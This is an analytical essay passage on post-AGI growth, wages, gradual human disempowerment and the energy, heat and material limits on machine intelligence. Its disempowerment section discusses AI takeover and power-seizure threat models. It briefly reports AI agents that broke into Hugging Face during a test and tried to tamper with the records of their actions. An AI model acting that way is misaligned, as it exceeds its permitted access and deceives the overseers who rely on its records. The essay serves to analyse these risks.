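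Hanson also assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Output then doubles every 16 years without machine workers and every 18 months with them.

Most of that difference comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stopped falling, the same equation would give growth of about 4.3% a year even with machine workers, as it does for today's economy. So the model supports very fast growth only while computers keep getting cheaper. Since 2023, the price of computing on AI chips has fallen slightly faster than Hanson assumes.

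As long as machines do only a few jobs, they make the remaining human jobs more valuable, and wages rise. Once machines can do nearly everything, employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. After ten years, wages are a thirty-second of what they were, while output is 90 times as large. People who live on wages are ruined, while anyone who owns a fixed share of all capital is 90 times as rich.

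Wages might not collapse if people valued being served by a human. If jobs that only people can do kept an exponent of 0.05 in the equation, instead of the 0.25 for all labour today, wages would rise with output again. The economy would then double every 27 months.

In Hanson's model, machines can produce almost everything while people own almost everything. But Hanson assumes that people keep a fixed share of capital and doesn't explain how they would do so.

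### Robots that build robots

Factories have to make robots out of metal, motors and chips, whereas Hanson's machine workers appear as soon as someone pays for them. Forethought argued in 2025 that robots could do this work themselves and set off an "industrial explosion", in which robots build the factories that build more robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used American industrial statistics to estimate how fast this could go in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

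Binder expects robots to be cheap once AI can control them. A humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car, so he thinks one might cost $30,000 in mass production. If it replaces labour that costs $30 an hour and works around the clock, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Binder then uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, includes the ore, electricity and machining that smelters need. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. He adds the robots and chips that would replace human workers. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

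| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Everything is reinvested | About a year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under two years |
| Half of output is reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs for the alternatives | Closer to two years than one |

Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them, but robots would supply the missing labour.

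Hanson needs better technology or cheaper computers to get this result, but Binder doesn't, because they make different assumptions about scale. Doubling everything in the economy, including workers, doubles output in Binder's calculation but raises it by only 71% in Hanson's. Binder's assumption is reasonable while land and raw materials are plentiful, and he calculates that costlier minerals would slow growth only a little.

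The first few years would be much slower, because today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. More people might work in factories during this period, because a shortage of machinery would make their work more valuable.

He also answers the objection that robots might be unable to do some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes that everyone could learn the remaining task, which would be hard if it were, say, maintaining the machines that print circuits on chips.

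In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Fin Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about these estimates. The person who shared the interview on an online forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This seems right, because input-output tables show how fast factories could multiply but not whether anyone would want them to. People could stop expanding production once they had satisfied most of their own wants. Binder expects rivalry to keep investment high, because a country that started two years before its rival would soon produce four times as much, including weapons. An economy that kept doubling for this reason would make mostly machinery, materials and energy, with only a small part of its output going to people.

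### What human work would earn

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to workers, assuming that AGI allows compute to do all economically valuable work and that compute keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on.

As compute becomes plentiful, the economy automates all bottleneck work. But people may keep doing some supplementary work permanently, because the compute needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

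Wages in the model settle at the value of the compute needed to replace the worker. Suppose a chip running all year could either do a translator's job or earn $20,000 doing something else. Clients would pay the translator up to about $20,000 a year, because beyond that the chip would be cheaper. If new software halved the computing that translation takes and nothing else changed, the limit would fall to $10,000.

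Restrepo finds that the share of total income paid for human work falls towards zero. In the long run, output is proportional to compute plus human labour, where labour is counted as the compute needed to replace it. If replacing each person takes as much compute as one brain, and machines have 100 times the capacity of all human brains combined, human work earns 1/101 of total income, or about 1%. Machines could reach that hundredfold lead by 2100 without an intelligence explosion.

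Labour's share of income can fall close to zero without wages falling to zero, because the share shrinks as the rest of the economy grows. The other 99% goes to whoever owns the compute, so people can still receive it. If every family owned some of the compute, they could all live well without working.

The result depends on both assumptions. If growth needed even one kind of work that compute couldn't do, the people who did it could demand higher and higher pay as everything else became abundant. If compute stopped growing, the share of income paid for human work would stop falling. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, and note that his striking predictions are about a world with abundant computing resources.

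### Gradual disempowerment

People could own the machines at the start and still lose control of them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a robot uprising or a sudden jump in AI ability. In their account, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so few companies can do well for long without workers and customers.

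Today, a government that ruins its citizens also loses tax revenue. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, a government could neglect most of its citizens and still pay its bills. Binder compares this to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore the population. He thinks citizens could lose political influence much as horses lost their place in farming and war once engines could replace them.

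Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that push in this direction:

- A company that has people check every AI decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and may go out of business.
- Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, while few such rules apply to AI.
- Students stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so fewer people can do those jobs or check the machines' work later.
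- AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for politics to correct the economy.

They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, their income might double while the economy grows a hundredfold, mostly for purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though measured economic output is high.

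*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone, so the change might not look like competition between people and machines at first. If a manager approves everything an AI assistant recommends, little human judgement goes into the company's decisions, even though a human still manages it. Teams like this could win business from more careful competitors.

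People can depend on machines without becoming powerless. They often delegate decisions but keep the ability to change their minds, as passengers do when they let a pilot fly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining it. Parliaments could still meet and pass laws after that point, but the laws would change nothing important.

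The same pressures could also leave a few people in charge. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the work of the state would let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd, but a ruler with an automated army and civil service wouldn't need their consent. Most people would then be powerless, although a human would still rule.

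### Why people might keep control

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit's include only feedback loops that make things worse, as if people would not resist as they lost influence. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, points out that people have often fought over new technologies and changed how societies used them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to walk through it. Local opposition was already stopping American data-centre projects in early 2026, when AI had replaced few workers.

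Jedlička thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's expectation of powerful AI, possibly before it exists. He calls this a "social singularity" and compares it to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. His argument makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who don't. Binder adds that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to the next state.

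The law also favours people at the outset. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer as long as governments have a reason to respect the vote. Norway shows that a state with large oil revenues can remain a democracy, but its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil. That suggests countries would do better to settle who controls automated industry before they depend on it.

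People may not keep their share of capital, even if they start with almost all of it. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and spend half of what it produces, so their capital doubles every 20 months. AI systems control the other 1%, reinvest everything and double their capital every year. The AI systems would own more than half of all capital in under 17 years. Governments could prevent this by taxing the faster-growing companies or by refusing to let AI systems own property. Without such rules, the owners who spent the smallest share of their returns would eventually own the most, whether people or machines.

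Intelligence is also only one source of power. Even an AI system that could win every argument would need people to sign contracts, unlock doors and connect power supplies. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Their forecasts exclude legal limits and the physical equipment that AI needs to act in the world, though they expect both to matter greatly. By Binder's own estimates, building that equipment would take years even after AGI. During that time, people would still run most power stations, ports and factories and could set conditions for the build-out. Giving AI systems control of these facilities would gradually weaken people's advantage.

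Finally, machines may not want power. Binder observes that nothing about a machine makes it prefer producing artillery shells to producing dinner plates. Kulveit's argument, however, relies on competition between companies and states, so it doesn't require machines to have ambitions. Even without grand ambitions, an AI system can act against the wishes of the people in charge while carrying out a task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were only supposed to be completing a test, and Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This behaviour still falls far short of seeking to rule anyone.

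Machines could therefore come to do most of the thinking through steady growth in computing alone. They could produce most of the output only if someone also built a vast number of robots. They could hold most of the power only if people gave up control or lost it, and kept failing to take it back.

### When the boundary blurs

The discussion so far has treated people and machines as separate groups. If they merged, as Kurzweil expects, nobody would need to take power from anyone. He considers even fully non-biological minds human, because their designs would derive from biological ones. It is uncertain whether brains and machines can be joined closely enough for such a merger.

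Kurzweil expects the machine part of an enhanced mind to at least double in power every year, while the biological part stays the same. If the machine part starts with a thousandth of the brain's capacity, it would catch up after ten years. After twenty, it would have a thousand times the brain's capacity, and neurons would do 0.1% of the person's thinking.

Hutter concludes that the biological brain would eventually become superfluous, and the rest of the mind might hardly notice if it stopped working. The enhanced person would then have become a digital mind without deciding to, and would be hard to tell apart from one of Moravec's heirs except by their memories of a human childhood.

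## The energy, heat and materials that machine intelligence needs

Digital minds of any kind, including uploaded human minds, need electricity, cooling and hardware. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, equivalent to drawing 55 gigawatts (GW) all year. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year, and by 50% at those that focus on AI.

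Data centres' electricity use was still only about 1.5% of the world total. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that it will double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Data centres would then use roughly 3% of the world's electricity.

### What is scarce now

The world is expected to add far more generating capacity than data centres need. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects 12,000 GW of new capacity over the next decade, as Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports. Data centres have a capacity of 120 GW and should add another 120 GW by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

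The difficulty is getting power to a particular site. Infobae reports that more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large users are waiting for grid connections. In Texas, large users had applied for over 230 GW by January 2026, though the state's record demand is 85 GW. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but the queue delays the serious ones too. A solar or wind farm takes one to five years to build, and a new transmission line can take three to five times as long.

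Some developers avoid the queue by building their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA calculates that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, because the supply has to continue when a turbine fails. Turbines are scarce, and a new order can take about five years to arrive, while transformers take two to three years.

The supply of AI chips depends on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Making a gigabyte of it takes three times as much factory capacity as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production. Until then, memory makers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year.

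More factories, power lines and turbines would end these shortages within years, or within about a decade for the grids that are slowest to expand. But if demand kept doubling, new shortages would appear.

Minerals are a more political problem. According to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, one country is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 minerals that matter for energy technology, with an average market share of about 70%. Some of these minerals also go into AI chips. By November 2025, more than half of the 20 were under some form of export control. Other countries could build their own refineries, but this would take years and probably cost more.

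If data centres contain very roughly 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, the 120 GW of data centres due by 2030 would need 3.6 million tonnes. The world's mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, so this is about two months' output, spread over several years. A much faster build-out would be harder to supply, because a new mine often takes more than a decade to open.

Water is mostly a local limit. Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and each litre carries away about 2.4 million joules of heat. If all the world's data centres removed all their heat this way, they would evaporate about 0.7 cubic kilometres a year, less than 0.02% of the fresh water that people withdraw. But a one-gigawatt site cooled this way would evaporate 13 billion litres a year, about as much as 240,000 people use at home at 150 litres a day each. That could be unacceptable in a dry region.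 Operators can cool with air or recirculated liquid instead, though this usually takes more electricity.

Kurzweil doesn't expect such shortages to last. In his opening chapter on The Kurzweil Library, he criticises people who worry about exhausting material resources while ignoring the wealth that nanotechnology and AI would create. He predicted that devices in the 2020s could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. No such device is close to being built. Even if one were, it could only rearrange matter, and the machines it made would still need energy and produce heat.

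### One AI chip for every person

By Carlsmith's central estimate, an H100 chip has about the raw computing capacity of one human brain. If everyone alive had one, the eight billion chips would draw 5.4 trillion watts, at 670 watts each, compared with 0.16 trillion watts for all human brains.

The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). That is an average of 3.7 trillion watts, and the chips alone would need nearly one and a half times as much. Servers, networks and cooling would roughly double the demand to 11 trillion watts, more than half of the roughly 20 trillion watts people use from all forms of energy, including fuel for cars and heating. These data centres would also contain about 320 million tonnes of copper, as much as the world's mines produce in 14 years.

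Better chips will reduce these figures. The growth rates of leading AI supercomputers imply that performance per watt has improved by about 25% a year. At that rate, in about 16 years a chip with the capacity of one brain would run on 20 watts.

A shortage of power could still delay the date when machines match the capacity of all brains. To meet the mid-2032 date, which assumes growth of 2.6 times a year, the chips' power use would have to more than double every year, even with a 25% annual gain in efficiency. It would rise from 10 GW in January 2026 to about 1,250 GW, not counting servers and cooling. That is equivalent to a third of all the electricity generated in 2025. The IEA expects all data centres together to average only about 114 GW in 2030.

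The IEA projects that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25% a year. Together with the gain in efficiency, that would raise computing capacity by a factor of 1.56 each year and move the date of parity from 2032 to about 2040. If electricity use instead kept growing at its 2025 rate of 50% a year, the date would be 2036. A shortage of power could delay parity by several years, but it wouldn't prevent machines from reaching it this century.

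### Kurzweil's figures at the Landauer limit

Kurzweil's forecasts are so large that physics may rule some of them out. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost information has to leave as heat. The least energy this takes is:

**energy per erased bit = kT ln 2**

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this gives a Landauer limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

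The following table assumes that machines work at room temperature and erase one bit per operation. The least power they need is then the number of operations per second multiplied by the Landauer limit. For comparison, the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

| Kurzweil's claim | Operations per second | Least power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
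| 2045: a billion times all human brains | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ watts | 15 times present world energy use |
| 2100: 10²⁴ times one brain | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹ watts | 250 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs |
| 2100: 10²⁴ times all human brains | 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ watts | about 800 times the Sun's output |

The reading in the last row fits Kurzweil's growth rates better, but on these assumptions it is impossible anywhere in the solar system. The reading in the middle row is impossible on Earth but would need only a tiny part of the Sun's output.

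The computation claimed for 2045 breaks no law of physics, but no realistic chip would be nearly efficient enough to achieve it. An H100 uses about 220 million times the Landauer limit for each operation. If efficiency improved by 25% a year until 2045, performing 10³⁵ operations per second would take about 10²¹ watts, or 8,000 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. To reach the power in the table, chips would have to become about 2.7 times as efficient every year. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil's figure counts only one year's production, so the total would be higher still if machines lasted several years.

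One erased bit per operation is also a generous assumption for ordinary computers. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many simple logic steps, most of which discard information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the other three input pairs produced it.

A reversible computer avoids this loss by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. The Landauer limit doesn't apply to such steps, so in principle they can use as little energy as the designer likes. A room-temperature machine running 10⁵⁰ operations per second on the Sun's output could erase at most one bit in every 800 operations.

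A reversible computer has to store intermediate results until it can undo them, and correcting errors erases bits. The computer also has to run slowly, because friction and electrical resistance waste more energy when a step happens faster. A slower machine needs more hardware to do the same work in the same time, so materials would become the scarce resource instead of energy. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, but nothing that could replace an AI chip.

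The limit falls in proportion to the computer's temperature. On Earth, cooling the computer saves no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use up the whole saving pumping the heat back up to the temperature of its surroundings. In deep space, at about 3 kelvins, the limit is roughly 110 times lower than at room temperature. Even there, the computation in the last row of the table would need seven times the Sun's output.

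Cold machines also have trouble getting rid of their heat, because the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. At 30 kelvins, a square metre radiates a ten-thousandth as much power as at 300. A shell radiating the Sun's whole output at 30 kelvins would need a radius about six times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

### From today's power use to all of Earth's sunlight

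Going from 55 GW to all the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take about 21 doublings. The time this takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate, because the starting point has little effect on the number of doublings. If data centres used twice as much electricity as the IEA estimates, it would take about 20 doublings instead of 21.

| Yearly growth in data-centre power | All electricity generated today (3.7 × 10¹² watts) | All energy used today (2 × 10¹³ watts) | As much heating as doubled carbon dioxide (2 × 10¹⁵ watts) | All sunlight the Earth absorbs (1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts) |
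|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 119 years | 167 years | 297 years | 412 years |
| 17% | 27 years | 38 years | 67 years | 93 years |
| 25% | 19 years | 26 years | 47 years | 65 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 15 years | 26 years | 36 years |
| 100% | 6 years | 8 years | 15 years | 21 years |

The years count from 2025. The lowest rate is the IEA's forecast for growth in world electricity demand in 2026 (*Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026). Data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, and that of AI-focused ones by 50%. The power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled each year.

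None of the rows is a forecast. At 50% a year, data centres would use as much electricity in 2036 as the whole world does today, and the IEA projects far less. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems typically follows an S-curve. But the table does show how quickly an industry that seems modest could reach a planetary limit. At 50% a year, data centres would go from using as much electricity as the world does today to using all of its sunlight in 26 years.

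### Waste heat

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Cooling moves the heat out of the building, but the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. If machines release more heat, the Earth warms until it radiates that much more.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts of extra heat per square metre, or 2 × 10¹⁵ watts over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Machines that released this much heat would warm the planet by roughly the same amount, about 3 °C once the oceans had finished warming. Human energy use now releases only a hundredth as much heat, which is why climate scientists worry far more about greenhouse gases than about waste heat.

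If machines added as much heat as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the planet would have to radiate twice as much as it does today. Since radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the planet's radiating temperature would have to rise by 19%, or nearly 50 °C. People and crops would die long before then, and water vapor from the oceans would trap more heat. The hotter surroundings would also make the machines' chips harder to cool.

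Changing the source of energy doesn't remove this limit. Nuclear power avoids carbon dioxide but still releases heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up in atoms. A power station that boils water to turn a turbine also loses about two units of heat for every unit of electricity. If such stations supplied the machines, the total heat would reach 2 × 10¹⁵ watts when the stations were generating only about 7 × 10¹⁴ watts of electricity.

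Solar power comes closest to an exception, since sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But panels are darker than many of the surfaces they cover. Suppose sand reflects 35% of sunlight, and the panels that replace it reflect 5% and turn 20% into electricity. The site then absorbs an extra 30% of the sunlight, so it adds more heat to the planet than the electricity it generates. Panels over dark ocean water would add very little extra heat. At an average of 40 watts of electricity per square metre, generating 2 × 10¹⁵ watts would take 50 million square kilometres of panels, equal to a third of the Earth's land, so machines would compete with farming for space.

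Robots that build robots could bring energy use to this limit soon. All energy use counts towards it, including that of factories and mines, and 6.6 doublings would take present use to 2 × 10¹⁵ watts. In Binder's calculation, an automated economy without fossil fuels doubles its output in a little under two years. If its energy use grew as fast from today's level, it would heat the Earth as much as doubled carbon dioxide in about 13 years.

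Governments would probably object earlier. A tenth as much heat would still warm the planet by about 0.3 °C, and machines would reach that level more than three doublings sooner. Governments could also allow machines to release more heat by removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting some sunlight back into space. Either could offset perhaps a few times 10¹⁵ watts, which would allow only another year or two of growth if the heat doubled every year.

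### More thinking per watt

Efficiency gains have not reduced the total power that AI uses. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, thanks to better software and hardware. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But people have moved on to more demanding uses, such as generating video, reasoning at length and running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it.

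Once total power has a ceiling, efficiency determines how much thinking machines can do. Suppose machines could use all of the 2 × 10¹⁵ watts that would heat the planet as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, and that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match a brain.

| Energy efficiency | Power for one brain's capacity | Capacity compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| The H100 | 670 watts | about 370 times |
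| The human brain | 20 watts | 12,500 times |
| The Landauer limit, one erased bit per operation | 3 millionths of a watt | about 80 billion times |

With this much power, even machines built with 2022 chip technology could do far more computing than people, though this estimate leaves out servers and cooling and assumes equally good software. The physical limits on Earth therefore allow machines that far exceed human intelligence, though not Kurzweil's largest numbers.

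If machine intelligence matched that of all human brains combined in 2050 and then grew 10% a year, it would be about a hundred times greater than theirs by 2100. That much intelligence looks easy to power. At the brain's efficiency, it would take 16 trillion watts, about four fifths of the world's current energy use, but chips only ten times more efficient than the brain would need less than half of today's electricity.

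Growth of 50% a year would bring a 600-millionfold lead. If chips stopped improving once they matched the brain's efficiency, that lead would take about 800 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If they kept improving by 25% a year until 2100, it would take only about 11 times today's energy use, well within the heat limit. But each operation would then use just 15 times the Landauer limit, enough to erase at most 15 bits. Ordinary logic erases far more than that for each multiplication, so reaching this efficiency would require working reversible computers.

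Ordinary transistors would probably stop improving long before that point. They have to switch with far more energy than the random motion of atoms supplies, or heat would flip them and cause constant errors. The brain does human-level thinking on 20 watts, but nobody knows how much better a machine could do.

Better software could get more work out of the same power. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for each erased bit, not for each thought, so a program that produces the same result with a tenth of the operations needs a tenth of the energy. This is partly how the energy per AI task could fall tenfold in a year while chips improved by only about 25%. Such gains presumably run out too, since every problem must take some minimum amount of computing, but researchers don't know that minimum for most of the work that people do.

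### Fusion, orbital data centres and the Sun

Fusion power would have an almost unlimited supply of fuel, because seawater contains a huge amount of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that most designs use. But data centres are not short of fuel, and a fusion plant would still need transformers, a grid connection and, in most designs, steam turbines. It would also add new heat to the Earth's surface, so fusion would reach the waste-heat limit as fast as any other thermal power station. Fusion could help machines go from using 55 GW to using many trillions of watts without burning carbon, but the waste-heat limit would prevent further growth.

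Orbital data centres would release their heat directly into space and avoid queues for grid connections, local water shortages and objections from neighbours. In an orbit that stays out of the Earth's shadow, a solar panel receives about 1,360 watts per square metre all the time. On the ground, even a sunny desert averages about 250, because of night, weather and the angle of the Sun.

A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about 3.3 square kilometres of solar panels if they turned 22% of the sunlight into electricity. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the machines would depend on radiators. At 27 °C, each side of a radiator gives off at most 460 watts per square metre, so the data centre would need more than a square kilometre of two-sided radiators. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the heat that chips can tolerate limits how hot the radiators can run.

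The main obstacle to putting data centres in orbit would be launching them. AI servers weigh around 10 kilograms per kilowatt. If panels, radiators and structure added only as much again, a gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes and take 200 launches of 100 tonnes each. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA is tracking 93 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 17 GW, which on these assumptions would have taken 3,400 launches. Engineers also couldn't easily repair or replace failed chips. Moving to orbit wouldn't ease the shortage of memory, and in the 2020s it would mostly mean waiting for rockets instead of a grid connection. It makes more sense as a way to deal with waste heat once computing uses trillions of watts, but building on that scale would probably require factories on the Moon or among the asteroids.

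The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture most of its light. The Sun gives off about 3 billion times as much power as the Earth absorbs. A shell of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. At one kilogram per square metre, it would need most of the mass of the planet Mercury.

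Taking Mercury apart would require about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules just to overcome its gravity. The sunlight the Earth absorbs would take nearly half a million years to supply that much energy, while the Sun's whole output would supply it in about 80 minutes. The builders would therefore have to use power from early collectors to lift the material for later ones, which is another feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues list such structures among the things even a superintelligence might not be able to build.

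Data-centre power would have to double about 53 times to go from 55 GW to the Sun's whole output, which means growing by more than 60% every year until 2100. Machines spread around the Sun also couldn't work as one fast mind, because a signal would take over 16 minutes to cross from one side of the Earth's orbit to the other. They would be more like a very large number of separate civilisations that communicate slowly.

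### Which limit comes first

If data-centre power grows by only 3.6% a year, data centres will use about 14 times as much electricity in 2100 as in 2025, or roughly a fifth of what the world generates today. That growth would not reach any planetary limit. Almost all further growth in machine intelligence would have to come from better chips and software, so efficiency would be the first lasting limit. If chips stopped improving once they could do a brain's work on 20 watts, data centres in 2100 would have about five times the capacity of all human brains, even if they spent no power on cooling. This lead would be much smaller than the one Kurzweil describes.

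Equipment is the first limit on doubling power use every year, and it already holds developers back because grid connections take five to ten years and memory makers can supply only enough for 25 GW of servers annually. The IEA says its projection of data-centre electricity use would be higher without such bottlenecks. AI could ease them by designing better equipment, and robots could ease them much more by building factories and power lines. If power use could then double every year, data centres would use as much electricity as the whole world does today by about 2031 and reach the waste-heat limit around 2040.

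Between these extremes, if growth is 17% to 25% a year, the suppliers of memory, turbines and power lines have a reasonable chance of keeping up. Data centres would then reach the heat limit between about 2072 and 2092. After that, their owners could add more machine intelligence only by getting more thinking from each watt or by moving the machines off the Earth.

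## Why food would no longer set the limit, and what happens to people

For most of history, the food supply limited the amount of thinking on Earth, because every new mind had a body that needed food. In 1798, the English cleric Thomas Malthus argued that this limit would keep most people poor forever.

When food is plentiful, more children survive and the population grows. But land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less to the harvest. Food per person falls until it is barely enough to live on, and then the population stops growing. Suppose four times as many farmers can grow only twice as much food. If a better plough then raises harvests by 20%, people eat better for a while, but the population grows by 44%, which brings food per person back to its old level.

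CORE Econ's *Unit 2 Technology and incentives* describes an economy stuck in this trap from the thirteenth to the sixteenth century and again in the eighteenth. In the nineteenth century, population and real wages rose together. According to Our World in Data's *Rising yields, falling hunger*, English yields are now about ten times as high as in the sixteenth century, and global yields have tripled over the last 60 years.

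People in richer countries also began to have fewer children, which Malthus had not expected. The United Nations (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Harvests need to grow only about 0.4% a year to keep up, and yields have recently grown 1.8% a year. The number of human brains will rise by only about a quarter, for reasons that have little to do with food.

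### What it costs to keep a machine mind running

Machine minds need energy, cooling and hardware but no food, so harvests would not limit the growth of machine intelligence. The subsistence cost of a machine mind is the cost of keeping it running. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 chip has the capacity of one brain. At late 2025 prices, the chip costs about $2,200 a year if it lasts five years. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $900 a year, assuming servers and cooling use as much power as the chip itself. The total is about $3,100 a year, not counting the purchase of servers and buildings.

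A chip can work all 8,760 hours of the year, so this comes to 35 cents an hour. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year at that rate would earn about $700, or less than $2 a day. If software ever made an H100 as capable as a person, a machine's subsistence wage could therefore be too low to keep a person alive.

### Hanson's copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson predicted that digital copies of human minds would multiply quickly and drive down wages, even as total wealth rose. He developed the argument in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which is about "ems", emulations made by scanning particular human brains and running them on computers.

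Suppose an em lawyer earns $50,000 a year and costs $3,100 to run. Someone could make another copy, charge less and still profit. Others could do the same until pay fell to roughly the running cost. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage would also have to cover a share of the em's training, plus whatever it took to get two productive ems to compete for the job. That share would be tiny, since a $1 million legal education divided among 100,000 copies comes to $10 each.

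Skilled workers would no longer be scarce, because an excellent lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. In a passage of the book that is printed on Econlib, Hanson predicts that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. He assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they don't organise to avoid competing with one another.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), doubts Hanson's estimate that such an economy would double every month. He expects zoning rules, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow it down. This is a good objection to the growth rate, but the bottlenecks would do little to protect wages. If chips were scarce, employers would pay more for each em, but most of the extra money would go to whoever owned the chips.

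Caplan also expects employers to copy the most docile workers, which would make low pay easier to impose. Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could raise pay, but ems could work from any country with a data centre, so one country's law might send the work elsewhere.

The argument applies to any workers that can be copied, including AI systems, so it doesn't depend on emulating a human brain, which nobody can do yet and perhaps nobody ever will. Owners will add copies of an AI system for as long as each one earns more than it costs, so the number of copies can grow even if the systems don't want children.

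A stronger objection is that demand for work might keep up with the supply of workers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe wages as depending on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough complex tasks that machines can't yet do, whereas Hanson's result depends on machines being able to do essentially everything.

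Even then, he expects people to live well as "retirees" on their investments, and Caplan writes on Econlib that the two largely agree. People would consume far more than they need to survive, while vastly more numerous machines would earn only enough to survive. This depends on people keeping what they own. Caplan points out that if ems live through about a hundred generations in one human year, even a 0.5% chance per generation that they seize people's property adds up to about 40% a year. He doesn't expect them to do so because he thinks they would be docile.

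### How much food people need

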